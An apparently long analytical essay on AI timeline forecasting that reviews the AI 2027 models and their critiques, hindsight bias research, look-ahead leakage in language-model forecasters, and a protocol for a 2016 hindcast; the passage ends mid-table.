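The AI 2027 model is an example of how variants of a single model can be hidden. The scenario came with a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods, the time-horizon extension, extends METR's series to the horizon that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. It uses the horizon at which systems succeed 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes in early 2025.

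The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, put 40% to 45% on the horizon growing faster than exponentially. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the central case, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then n doublings take

t = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the total approaches 45 months as n grows but never exceeds it, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029. A computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date depends only on T and r, so the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if today's systems had a horizon of a nanosecond.

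The forecasters' disagreement about the target also has little effect on the forecast date. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought ten years. In working time, Lifland's target is about 80 times Jurkovic's, or a little over six doublings. If every doubling took 4.5 months, Lifland's target would come 28 months later than Jurkovic's. On the accelerating curve it comes less than eight months later, so the date depends largely on the choice of curve.

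Lifland and his colleagues give two arguments for this shape. The first is that a horizon is a length of human working time, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computation, the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. The second is that long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a horizon of one year to two should be easier than going from one minute to two.

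titotal doubted that anyone would ever reach an infinite horizon, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. In the comments, others answered that the AI would get proportionally more time too. titotal then asked what would drive the last stretch of the curve, where the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Five weeks is hardly long enough to train a new model. The case for some acceleration eventually seems reasonable to me only as far as it goes: it doesn't say when the acceleration starts or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

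### Six curves through the same points

A model with this shape should at least match METR's earlier measurements when run backwards, a test the AI Futures team calls a backcast. titotal ran this test and found that the accelerating curve missed the historical data badly, while the constant-rate curve came closer. Part of the error came from how the model accounted for AI tools speeding up AI research. In Lifland's version, the tools made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The code moved between these values in equal percentage steps, so when run backwards the factor fell below 1, to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down.

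Lifland replied that this was a bug. He had meant to apply the steps to the gain above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. The factor is then 1.9 at the halfway point and never drops below 1 in the past. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fitted the old measurements much better, and the constant-rate curve fitted the earliest ones worse. Lifland attributed the improvement largely to luck, since nobody on the team had tried the backcast before publication.

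That admission makes the corrected fit slightly more convincing, because nobody can have tuned the original parameters to produce it. But the bug was found because one curve fitted badly. The same bug had made the constant-rate curve look better than it should have, so nobody had a reason to look for an error there. If people look for mistakes only when a backcast fails, the surviving version will tend to fit the past better than it should.

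A good fit would not have settled much anyway. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fit about equally well, but by 2030 the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while the other, whose doubling rate rises steadily without diverging, reaches a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a reason for taking certain data points seriously, and endorsed none of them.

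| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

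These forecasts are now frozen. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about a working week, far short of 1.5 months, so the first two curves are already too high. An analyst who hindcasts from June 2025 today could drop those two curves, keep the third or fourth, and report that an accelerating trend had forecast the following year quite well.

AI 2027's second method estimated when AI systems would match the best human score of about 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, but the simulation did not use this curve. Each forecaster entered a date by judgement, informed by the curve, and Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead of assuming it, the fitted curve put AI systems close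 to their maximum score already. Lifland thought this made no sense, because known solutions scored 1.0, twice that maximum, and he is probably right about the ceiling.

The method then added estimates of how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between passing the benchmark and doing the real job. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that such forecasts have a poor history, because people discover more gaps once they have crossed the ones they listed. The reply accepts part of this and gives the example of chess, which people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master. Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasts of this type failed, so the method's failure rate is also unknown.

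### A curve drawn to reach 2027

The graph that most readers of AI 2027 saw came from neither method. It showed a curve passing through METR's measurements and reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027, when one appears in the story. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%.

Lifland explained the difference in the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He said the 15% was "set to roughly get SC [superhuman coder] at the right time". He described the curve as a simplified version of the model, in which the higher rate roughly represented the effect of AI tools on research. The team had not compared the curve with the model's own output before release. Lifland had planned to use a real simulation but ran out of time.

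The wait depends heavily on the rate. A horizon of 1.5 months is about ten doublings from 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the wait would be as follows.

| Each doubling shorter than the last by | Months to reach 1.5 months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 15% | 24 |
| 20% | 20 |

Anyone free to choose the rate can therefore place the milestone almost anywhere within a two-year range, and 11 noisy measurements do little to narrow the choice. The team had settled on March 2027 and nearly finished the scenario before METR published its data, but a reader looking at the graph would naturally think the date came from that data.

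The graph also left out METR's two oldest points, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team told titotal that these horizons were too short to mean anything, but the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, compared with two for GPT-3. METR measured the early points with a different set of very short tasks, which is a decent reason to distrust them. Still, the curve fit the data worse with them included, and readers could not tell from the graph that they had been left out.

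After publication, Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, cited new OpenAI models that landed close to the curve as support for it, though Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call". The team later found another bug, which had made the curve steeper in 2025 than nearly all of the forecasting model's own simulations. Lifland argued that the mistake had understated their case, because the new models would have been above the correct curve. He is right about the direction of the error, but readers were comparing the new models with a curve that the forecasting model had not produced. The team apologised, relabelled the graph and added real simulations to it.

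Lifland also wrote that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He added that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's beliefs too. Because the influence may have run both ways, it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of the forecast came from the data.

### What the corrections and revisions changed

The team paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the research-speed bug alone moved the time-horizon method's median back by nine months. All the corrections together, including a few the team found itself, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

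This supports either the critics or the team, depending on what one thought the model was for. titotal considered its structure unjustified and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition, and that a 30% chance by 2027 is still a reason to prepare. They disagree less about the evidence than about how much support a model needs before anyone acts on it. titotal wanted strong theory or a record of matching data, but neither exists because nobody has built the technology yet.

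In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single new model. With Lifland's parameters, the dates for a superhuman coder developed like this:

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| April 2025, time-horizon method | August 2027 |
| April 2025, benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 |
| Time-horizon method after corrections | November 2029 |
| December 2025 model | December 2031 |

The last date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median, and the others are medians of many simulations, so they are not exactly comparable. For a closer comparison, the team ran the old time-horizon method the same way, with accelerating growth, and got January 2027. It attributed the difference of about five years to these changes:

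- AI tools speed up research less before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research (about two years).
- Computation and research staff grow more slowly (about one year).
- Experiments need computation as well as people (about one year).
- Other parameters changed, mostly those for the growth of the time horizon (about one year).

Only about 0.6 years of the last item, or roughly an eighth of the move, came directly from new measurements, which showed horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. The new growth paths for computation and staff may also reflect new evidence, but they are projections. The team said that better modelling had mattered more than new evidence.

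Even that eighth depends on the chosen start date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, the horizon's doubling time was about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Measured from April, when the forecast was published, it was about five months.

Although other changes moved the forecast later, the team also decided that it should have put more than 45% on accelerating growth, which by itself makes the date earlier. It kept the same formula but changed the central rate, so that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last instead of 10%. It rejected a much faster rate of 30% because that seemed too aggressive compared with other trends and because it fitted the past badly. The second reason is sensible for choosing a parameter, but it means that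 the new model's fit to the past is no longer an independent test of it.

The AI Futures Project subtitled its next update, in April 2026, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which suggests that its dates had moved earlier this time. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. By February, METR's time horizon estimate for the best system had risen from about five hours to about 12. When forecasters announce in advance which evidence would change their forecast, readers can more easily tell whether a later change came from new data or from second thoughts about the model.

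In August 2026, the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) suggested that the scenario's date for superhuman AI and the shape of its path had been "somewhat reasonable" when the team wrote it, and Lifland broadly agreed. It is fair to judge a frozen forecast by whether it was reasonable when written, as long as the reasons people give are ones they already had in April 2025.

Revising a model like this is good practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, argued that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen. If critics treated every revision as an admission of failure, forecasters would keep their models private. The team also published a record of its changes, which few forecasters do. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's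 median dates as far back as 2018, next to the output of each version of the model.

If someone reruns the December 2025 model from, say, 2023 and it matches the next two years, treating it as the only model tried overstates the evidence. By December 2025, the team had discarded two methods, fixed several bugs, changed the growth rate and tried other formulas for the accelerating curve without finding a better one that was equally simple. These versions are so similar that they count as far fewer independent attempts. But each change gave the team a chance to move closer to what it already knew about 2023 to 2025, whether or not it meant to. Data from after December 2025 don't have this problem and can be used to test every version at once, including the April 2025 ones the team has since abandoned.

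### Three methods with similar dates

One might hope to escape the problem by checking a model against other methods. The December 2025 review includes three that give similar dates:

- Extending the time horizon, the team's own method, gives a superhuman coder around the end of 2031.
- Extending AI revenue from about $20 billion a year, at the recent growth of 4.1 times a year, reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of the world's economic output.
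- Brain-based models with recent data give dates between the late 2020s and 2034.

The close agreement among these three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They use different units, but all of them extend the growth of the same few companies during the same few years. Larger computing budgets raised benchmark scores, better systems brought in more revenue, and that revenue, along with investment made in the hope of more, paid for more computation. If investors lose patience or chip factories cannot keep up, all three trends will slow together.

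The dates are also close partly because, when growth is fast, very different targets give similar dates. It is not clear why AI should count as human-level at $100 trillion in revenue. Lowering the target to $10 trillion moves the date only to spring 2030, and lowering it to $1 trillion moves it to 2028, so a hundredfold change in the target shifts the date by a little over three years. Almost any target would have given a date within a few years of 2030, so the agreement is little evidence that anyone chose the right one. The growth rate matters much more. If revenue only doubled every year, it would reach $100 trillion in 2038.

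The brain-based models agreed with the others only after an update. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, and the date moved by about a decade when people entered the faster growth of the following years. Part of the agreement therefore comes from using the same recent period of fast growth in each method.

The choice of methods matters too. The same review mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. The team gave this little weight because most of those surveyed had probably not thought much about the question, and their answers changed a lot with the wording. That may well be right, but a count of the methods that agree should also include the ones that don't. Kokotajlo trusted the revenue method less than the team's model and gave it only some weight, which seems about right because the two share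 most of their assumptions.

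## Can a person or a language model forecast as if the outcome were unknown?

Many inputs to a timeline model are judgements. Nobody can look up what weight the evolution anchor deserved in 2016, or how likely it seemed then that companies would keep paying for larger training runs. Anyone running a hindcast today has to supply these numbers as if the past ten years had not happened, and people are bad at this. A language model could do better in principle, because its developers can stop its training data at a chosen date, but later information still gets into the model in several ways.

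### People who know the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

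Students who had read only a description of the conflict gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average. Those who had also read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four different events, and the reported outcome got a higher probability in all 24 comparisons. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

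Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In the Gurkha passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told that the British had won rated this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while students told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, the 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues on predicting text looks like an important clue to someone who has used a modern language model, but in 2016 it might have looked like one paper among hundreds.

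In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of other students who did not, and the difference was 8.7 points. This task is close to what an analyst does when working out what forecasters in 2016 would have thought.

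Asking people to recall their earlier forecasts does not solve the problem either. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the probabilities of various events on the trips. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. AI researchers asked today what they expected in 2016 could make the same mistake, even if they were honest.

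Some change of mind after an event is reasonable. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four wars like the Gurkha one, of which the Gurkhas won two. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge should put their chances in the next war above 50%. But a hindcast of the fifth war should use the earlier 50%. Similarly, an analyst who has rightly learned from the success of language models will still give the wrong weights for 2016.

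Doubling the odds may have only a modest effect on a forecast. In the earlier example, language modelling had 10% of the weight in 2016 and the forecast came to 15%. If hindsight doubles the odds on language modelling, its weight becomes 18% and the forecast rises to about 19%. Leaving out the other proxies caused a much larger error, giving a forecast of 60%. However, hindsight may affect an analyst today, who has read about language models for years, more than it affected Fischhoff's students, who had known the outcome for a few minutes.

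The size of the effect is also uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants, in repeating the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2025.

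Telling people to ignore the outcome does little, but asking them to explain how things could have gone differently seems to help. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that neuropsychologists showed less of it when they first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis. But when Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people for ten ways an event might have turned out otherwise, the real outcome seemed more inevitable to them, probably because ten were hard to find. An analyst could write down one or two good reasons for each proxy before setting the weights, though this reduces the bias without removing it.

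### How later knowledge reaches a language model

A person who knows the outcome cannot unlearn it, but some language models were trained only on data from before the event. FutureSearch gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose training data end in July 2025. Without web access, it cannot name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November, so researchers can ask it for a probability and score the answer. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training a model only on text up to 2019 and testing whether it can forecast events such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

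Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that tests of this kind are easy to get wrong, partly because published cutoff dates are unreliable. Developers publish these dates to warn users about out-of-date answers, and may collect later data when they adjust a model to people's preferences. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model's answers normally agreed with that. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The model might have guessed, since newspapers had reported plans for the meeting in October. Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release, makes such leaks less likely.

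Search engines are a bigger problem. Forecasting systems usually search the web, and researchers try to restrict the results to pages from before the vantage date, but website owners edit old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Deleting such pages creates another bias, because the original versions may have pointed towards the wrong outcome and misled a forecaster at the time.

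Even unedited pages can leak information through their ranking, because today's search engine orders them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology came near the top, though few people outside the field had heard of it then. A search for 2016 articles about the future of AI will probably have the same problem, with the papers that led to modern language models near the top.

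A question can also reveal its own answer. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 has to say whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that the question has already been resolved can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

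Writing questions from later news reports creates a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimated that over 90% of the questions in that set were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

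This criticism applies to the target in the earlier example, a single system with several language skills by 2020. That describes GPT-3, and few people in 2016 would have thought to ask about it. A fairer list of targets would also include things someone in 2016 might well have asked about that did not happen by 2020, such as driverless taxis in most large cities.

Several correct forecasts may also depend on one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone forecasting American politics for 2025 could have assumed one winner of the 2024 election and, if that guess was right, answered many questions correctly. Similarly, a model from 2016 that assumed larger training runs would keep producing better models would have done well on questions about training computation, spending and test scores. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasts made from several different dates,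 so that no single event determines the result.

### Instructions to ignore what came later

Few capable models have training data that ends early enough for a hindcast of several years. Some researchers have therefore instructed newer models to use only what people knew before a given date. Fischhoff gave students a similar instruction in his second experiment.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the training cutoff of every model, and the rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models scored better on the older questions. Li and colleagues then told the models to use only knowledge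 from before January 2023, which closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covered those events heavily.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length before answering referred to later events in only about 1% of cases, slightly less often than other models, but the gap that remained after the instruction was larger for them (0.086, against 0.064 for the others).

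The newer questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On later questions, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek, so leakage probably explains much of the gap. But neither model's score shows how well a forecaster in January 2023 would have done, because even GPT-5.1 had seen more than a year and a half of news from after that date.

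Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three models first restate their supposed cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. The test questions came from earlier work on such prompts. The hardest were about something that a later event had affected, but didn't mention the event. On these, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date 51% of the time with the plain instruction and 66% with both additions. Asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy to 25%, possibly because its reasoning then brought in the later facts.

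Setting the weights for a 2016 hindcast belongs to this hard type because a question about how much weight to put on games or language need not mention GPT-3, but GPT-3 has changed nearly everything people have since written about both. Even with the best prompts, the models Asai and colleagues tested failed on about 30% or more of the hardest questions.

### Testing whether a model has seen the answer

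If leakage is hard to prevent, an analyst might at least measure it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which they revised in June 2026, do this for forecasts of share prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with training data up to December 2023, a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the probability that it assigns to the first two answers:

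LAP = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company and the date 29 July 2020, the model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". Since the question contains no news, a confident and correct answer has to come from the training data.

Gao and colleagues then had the model read 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 and classify each as good, neutral or bad for the share price. They fitted the following equation, in which F is the model's forecast (1, 0 or −1):

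next-day return = b₁ × F + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (F × LAP)

If b₃ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better for the companies and dates that the model seems to remember. The estimate was positive and highly significant. On average, a one-step increase in F predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and raising LAP by one standard deviation strengthened this effect by about a third. In a similar test, where the model predicted companies' investment from what managers told analysts, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

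For 2024, after the training data ended, LAP fell below 0.0001 for every company and date, and b₃ was no longer significant. The fall in LAP is good evidence that it measures memory. The result for b₃ is weaker evidence, because LAP varies too little near zero to estimate b₃ well. Headlines may also matter more for heavily covered companies, which a model remembers best. The most direct evidence of memory is that the model's answers predicted returns even when the question included no news.

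The test shows whether memory affects the forecasts, but not by how much. In his *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), the finance researcher Jingyu He wrote that it is an open question how much of the apparent predictability memory explains. There are also far too few outcomes in AI progress to run the regression. An analyst could still use the test's first step and ask a model, with no other information, which kind of AI advanced most between 2016 and 2020. If the model answers confidently, the analyst should not use it to set the weights for a 2016 hindcast. If it answers "unknown", it may still have absorbed some information about what happened, as the reasoning models in Li and colleagues' study had.

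*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measures how look-ahead bias affects trading returns. Language models managed a portfolio of five large technology shares from April to September 2021, a period covered by the standard models' training data, and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the shares returned about 25% in both periods. The table gives each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

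| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying the shares that had recently done worst | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Pitinf-Large is a commercial model with an effective cutoff of January 2020, so its training data should cover neither period. The standard models lost most of their advantage in 2024, which is consistent with leakage. But random trading and buying the worst performers, which leakage cannot help, also did more than ten points worse in 2024, so some of the drop may come from the market. Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept and recommends testing on at least 20 to 30 shares and four or more periods.

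Another, more basic flaw in comparing scores from before and after a cutoff is that scores can fall over time even when no answers have leaked. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, with gaps in Brier score of up to 0.061 after allowing for how well human forecasters had done. These models had better information about the months just after their cutoff than about later ones. The 0.061 gap is nearly as large as those that Li and colleagues found, so part of theirs may have the same cause rather than leakage, although the two studies measured the gap differently.

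Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because memory of outcomes stops there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to give the same questions to a similar model that cannot have seen the answers, and subtract its change in score from that of the model being tested. With these methods, they found a clear sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison.

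Even a partial memory of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's error. Suppose an honest forecast from 2016 gives a 15% chance to an event that then happens. Its Brier score is 0.85², or 0.72. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 57.5%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.425², or 0.18. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

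By the same formula, leakage distorts a hindcast most when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Both are true of the rise of language models, so a modern language model is a particularly poor choice for hindcasting AI progress.

### Saving the web in advance

To avoid the problems with search engines, FutureSearch saves web pages before it knows the outcome. When it prepares a forecasting question, its software collects everything relevant, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. In later tests, the forecasting system can search only those pages. FutureSearch's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and a second had 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages.

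This deals with edited pages and with rankings based on later events. It doesn't help if the model already learned the answer in training, so FutureSearch tests only a few months back. FutureSearch says that going back a year or more would require an older and much weaker model.

FutureSearch sells forecasts, including forecasts of company results for investors, so it benefits if its tests look sound. It reports never having seen leakage from updates made to a model after its training cutoff, but it published no details of those checks with the claim. It also warns customers not to trust accuracy figures from backtests, and points to a portfolio based on forecasts from August 2025. By its own account, the portfolio had returned 26.6% by May 2026, against 16.9% for the S&P 500. Those forecasts were fixed in advance, which makes them better evidence than a backtest, but nine months is a short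 record.

Nobody made a collection like this for AI forecasting in 2010 or 2016. Analysts can recover many old pages from general web archives, and research papers usually have reliable dates. But analysts would have to decide now which pages a forecaster would have read then, and their search for "relevant" pages would favour those about neural networks and language.

### Models trained only on old text

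Researchers have recently trained several language models only on text from before a chosen date, and some of these models cover the right years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which is mainly about a model of Polish from before 1918, describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. They were trained on news and on Wikipedia pages reconstructed as they stood at the time. Another series, ChronoGPT, has a model for each year from 1999 to 2024, including 2010 and 2016.

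The TiMaGPT models are the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, and can only continue a text, so they would be of little use for weighing arguments about anchors. Gao and colleagues mention a larger effort by Kelly and colleagues (2026), who trained a model with four billion parameters on a trillion tokens selected by date.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, so there should be enough text from before 2016 to train a model of about GPT-3's size, or a somewhat larger one. But Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models, and a developer limited to reliably dated text from before 2016 could not come close to that. The resulting model would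 be much weaker than the ones researchers now test as forecasters.

Later knowledge can get into training data even when the documents are old. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old texts. The older software they used instead makes many mistakes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that in controlled tests, models trained on its raw output reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Text from 2016 is mostly digital already, so scanning is less of a problem, but someone would have to find the original versions of pages that have since changed.

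One can check whether a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff by measuring how improbable it rates descriptions of dated events. *Introducing talkie*, the developers' own report, shows this improbability rising for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelling off. Descriptions of recent events might also be harder to predict for other reasons, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, recommends comparing the result with a control model. Talkie has an obvious control because, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computation. A similar pair in which the older model had a 2016 cutoff would allow the second of Zhang and Stadie's corrections, provided that the older model is good enough to forecast.

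Training such a model to answer questions can introduce modern knowledge. Talkie's developers trained it to follow instructions with examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a modern language model to judge its answers. That judge may reward answers that agree with what people believe today. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) allowed only vocabulary from their historical sources in the training answers, and used 2,344 events to test whether the resulting model kept to its cutoff.

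A good language model trained on text up to the end of 2016 would probably be most useful for setting the weights on the proxies. If asked which kinds of AI would advance fastest, it would tend to reproduce the views common in 2016, which are close to what a hindcast needs. Given what Andrew Ng and others were writing then, it would probably favour image recognition and games. It would be less useful for imitating an unusually careful forecaster such as Cotra, because few people in 2016 wrote about AI that way.

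The developers would still have to use present-day methods, probably a transformer, which dates from 2017, with its size set by scaling laws from 2020. This is a milder problem than leaked text because a network's design contains no facts about what happened after 2016. But the developers would know the right forecasts while making many choices about the data, the model's size and how it learns to answer questions. If they trained several versions and kept the one with the most optimistic forecasts for language models, they would be snooping in the same way as an analyst who tries several starting years for a trend.

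## Which safeguards limit hindsight, and what do they cost?

Training a language model on old text could help limit hindsight in one part of a rerun, setting the weights. An analyst would still have to keep hindsight out of the data, the list of options and the choice of what to report. Other fields have safeguards for these, but each takes time or labour, or makes the result less impressive.

### A protocol for a 2016 rerun

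To estimate what biological anchors would have forecast at the end of 2016, an analyst following the protocol below makes nearly every judgement before first running the model.

1. Rebuild the data as they stood on 31 December 2016. The analyst collects papers, hardware prices and datasets from archives, in the versions available that day, and estimates training computation only from details published by then. A rule fixed in advance decides which systems count, for example every paper at the main conferences that names its hardware and training time.
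2. List every proxy, anchor, spending path and data window that somebody defended in writing before 2017, including those that look silly now. A second person searches independently, and the list includes whatever either of them finds.
3. Ask people who do not know the purpose of the exercise to set the weights, using only the archived documents.
4. Fix the target and the scoring rule. Then publish a hash of the whole plan, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
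5. Run every variant and log every run, including failed ones.
6. Report all the forecasts and the share that came near the target, next to the result of simply extending the recent trend.

Rebuilding the data excludes later figures and corrections, and the inclusion rule retains systems that have since been forgotten. Rebuilding the data is the most laborious step, because nobody had published a series of training computation by 2016. It does not remove hindsight from the model's structure, because the analyst still decided to look for training computation.

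Blinding the people who set the weights helps because even careful forecasters can drift towards an answer they already hold. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it might have been "subconsciously biased" when choosing parameters for its latest model. Its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the output of a simpler version before he set some of his. People who don't know what the weights are for have no result to aim at. But they still know how AI turned out, and Fischhoff's students overestimated how likely the reported outcome had been even though they had no stake in it. It would also be hard to find people who know the AI research of 2016 well and can't guess the purpose of the questions.

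### 120 variants, 24 forecasts

This example uses invented inputs to forecast the largest training run of 2020, which was GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 operations. The analyst can choose among four proxies, five anchors, three spending paths and two data windows, which gives 120 variants. The proxy determines which past systems count, and therefore the size of the largest run at the end of 2016. The data window determines how fast hardware seems to be getting cheaper.

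| Choice | Options (invented) |
|---|---|
| Largest run so far, by proxy | Image recognition 3 × 10^19, language modelling 10^20, translation 10^21, games 3 × 10^21 |
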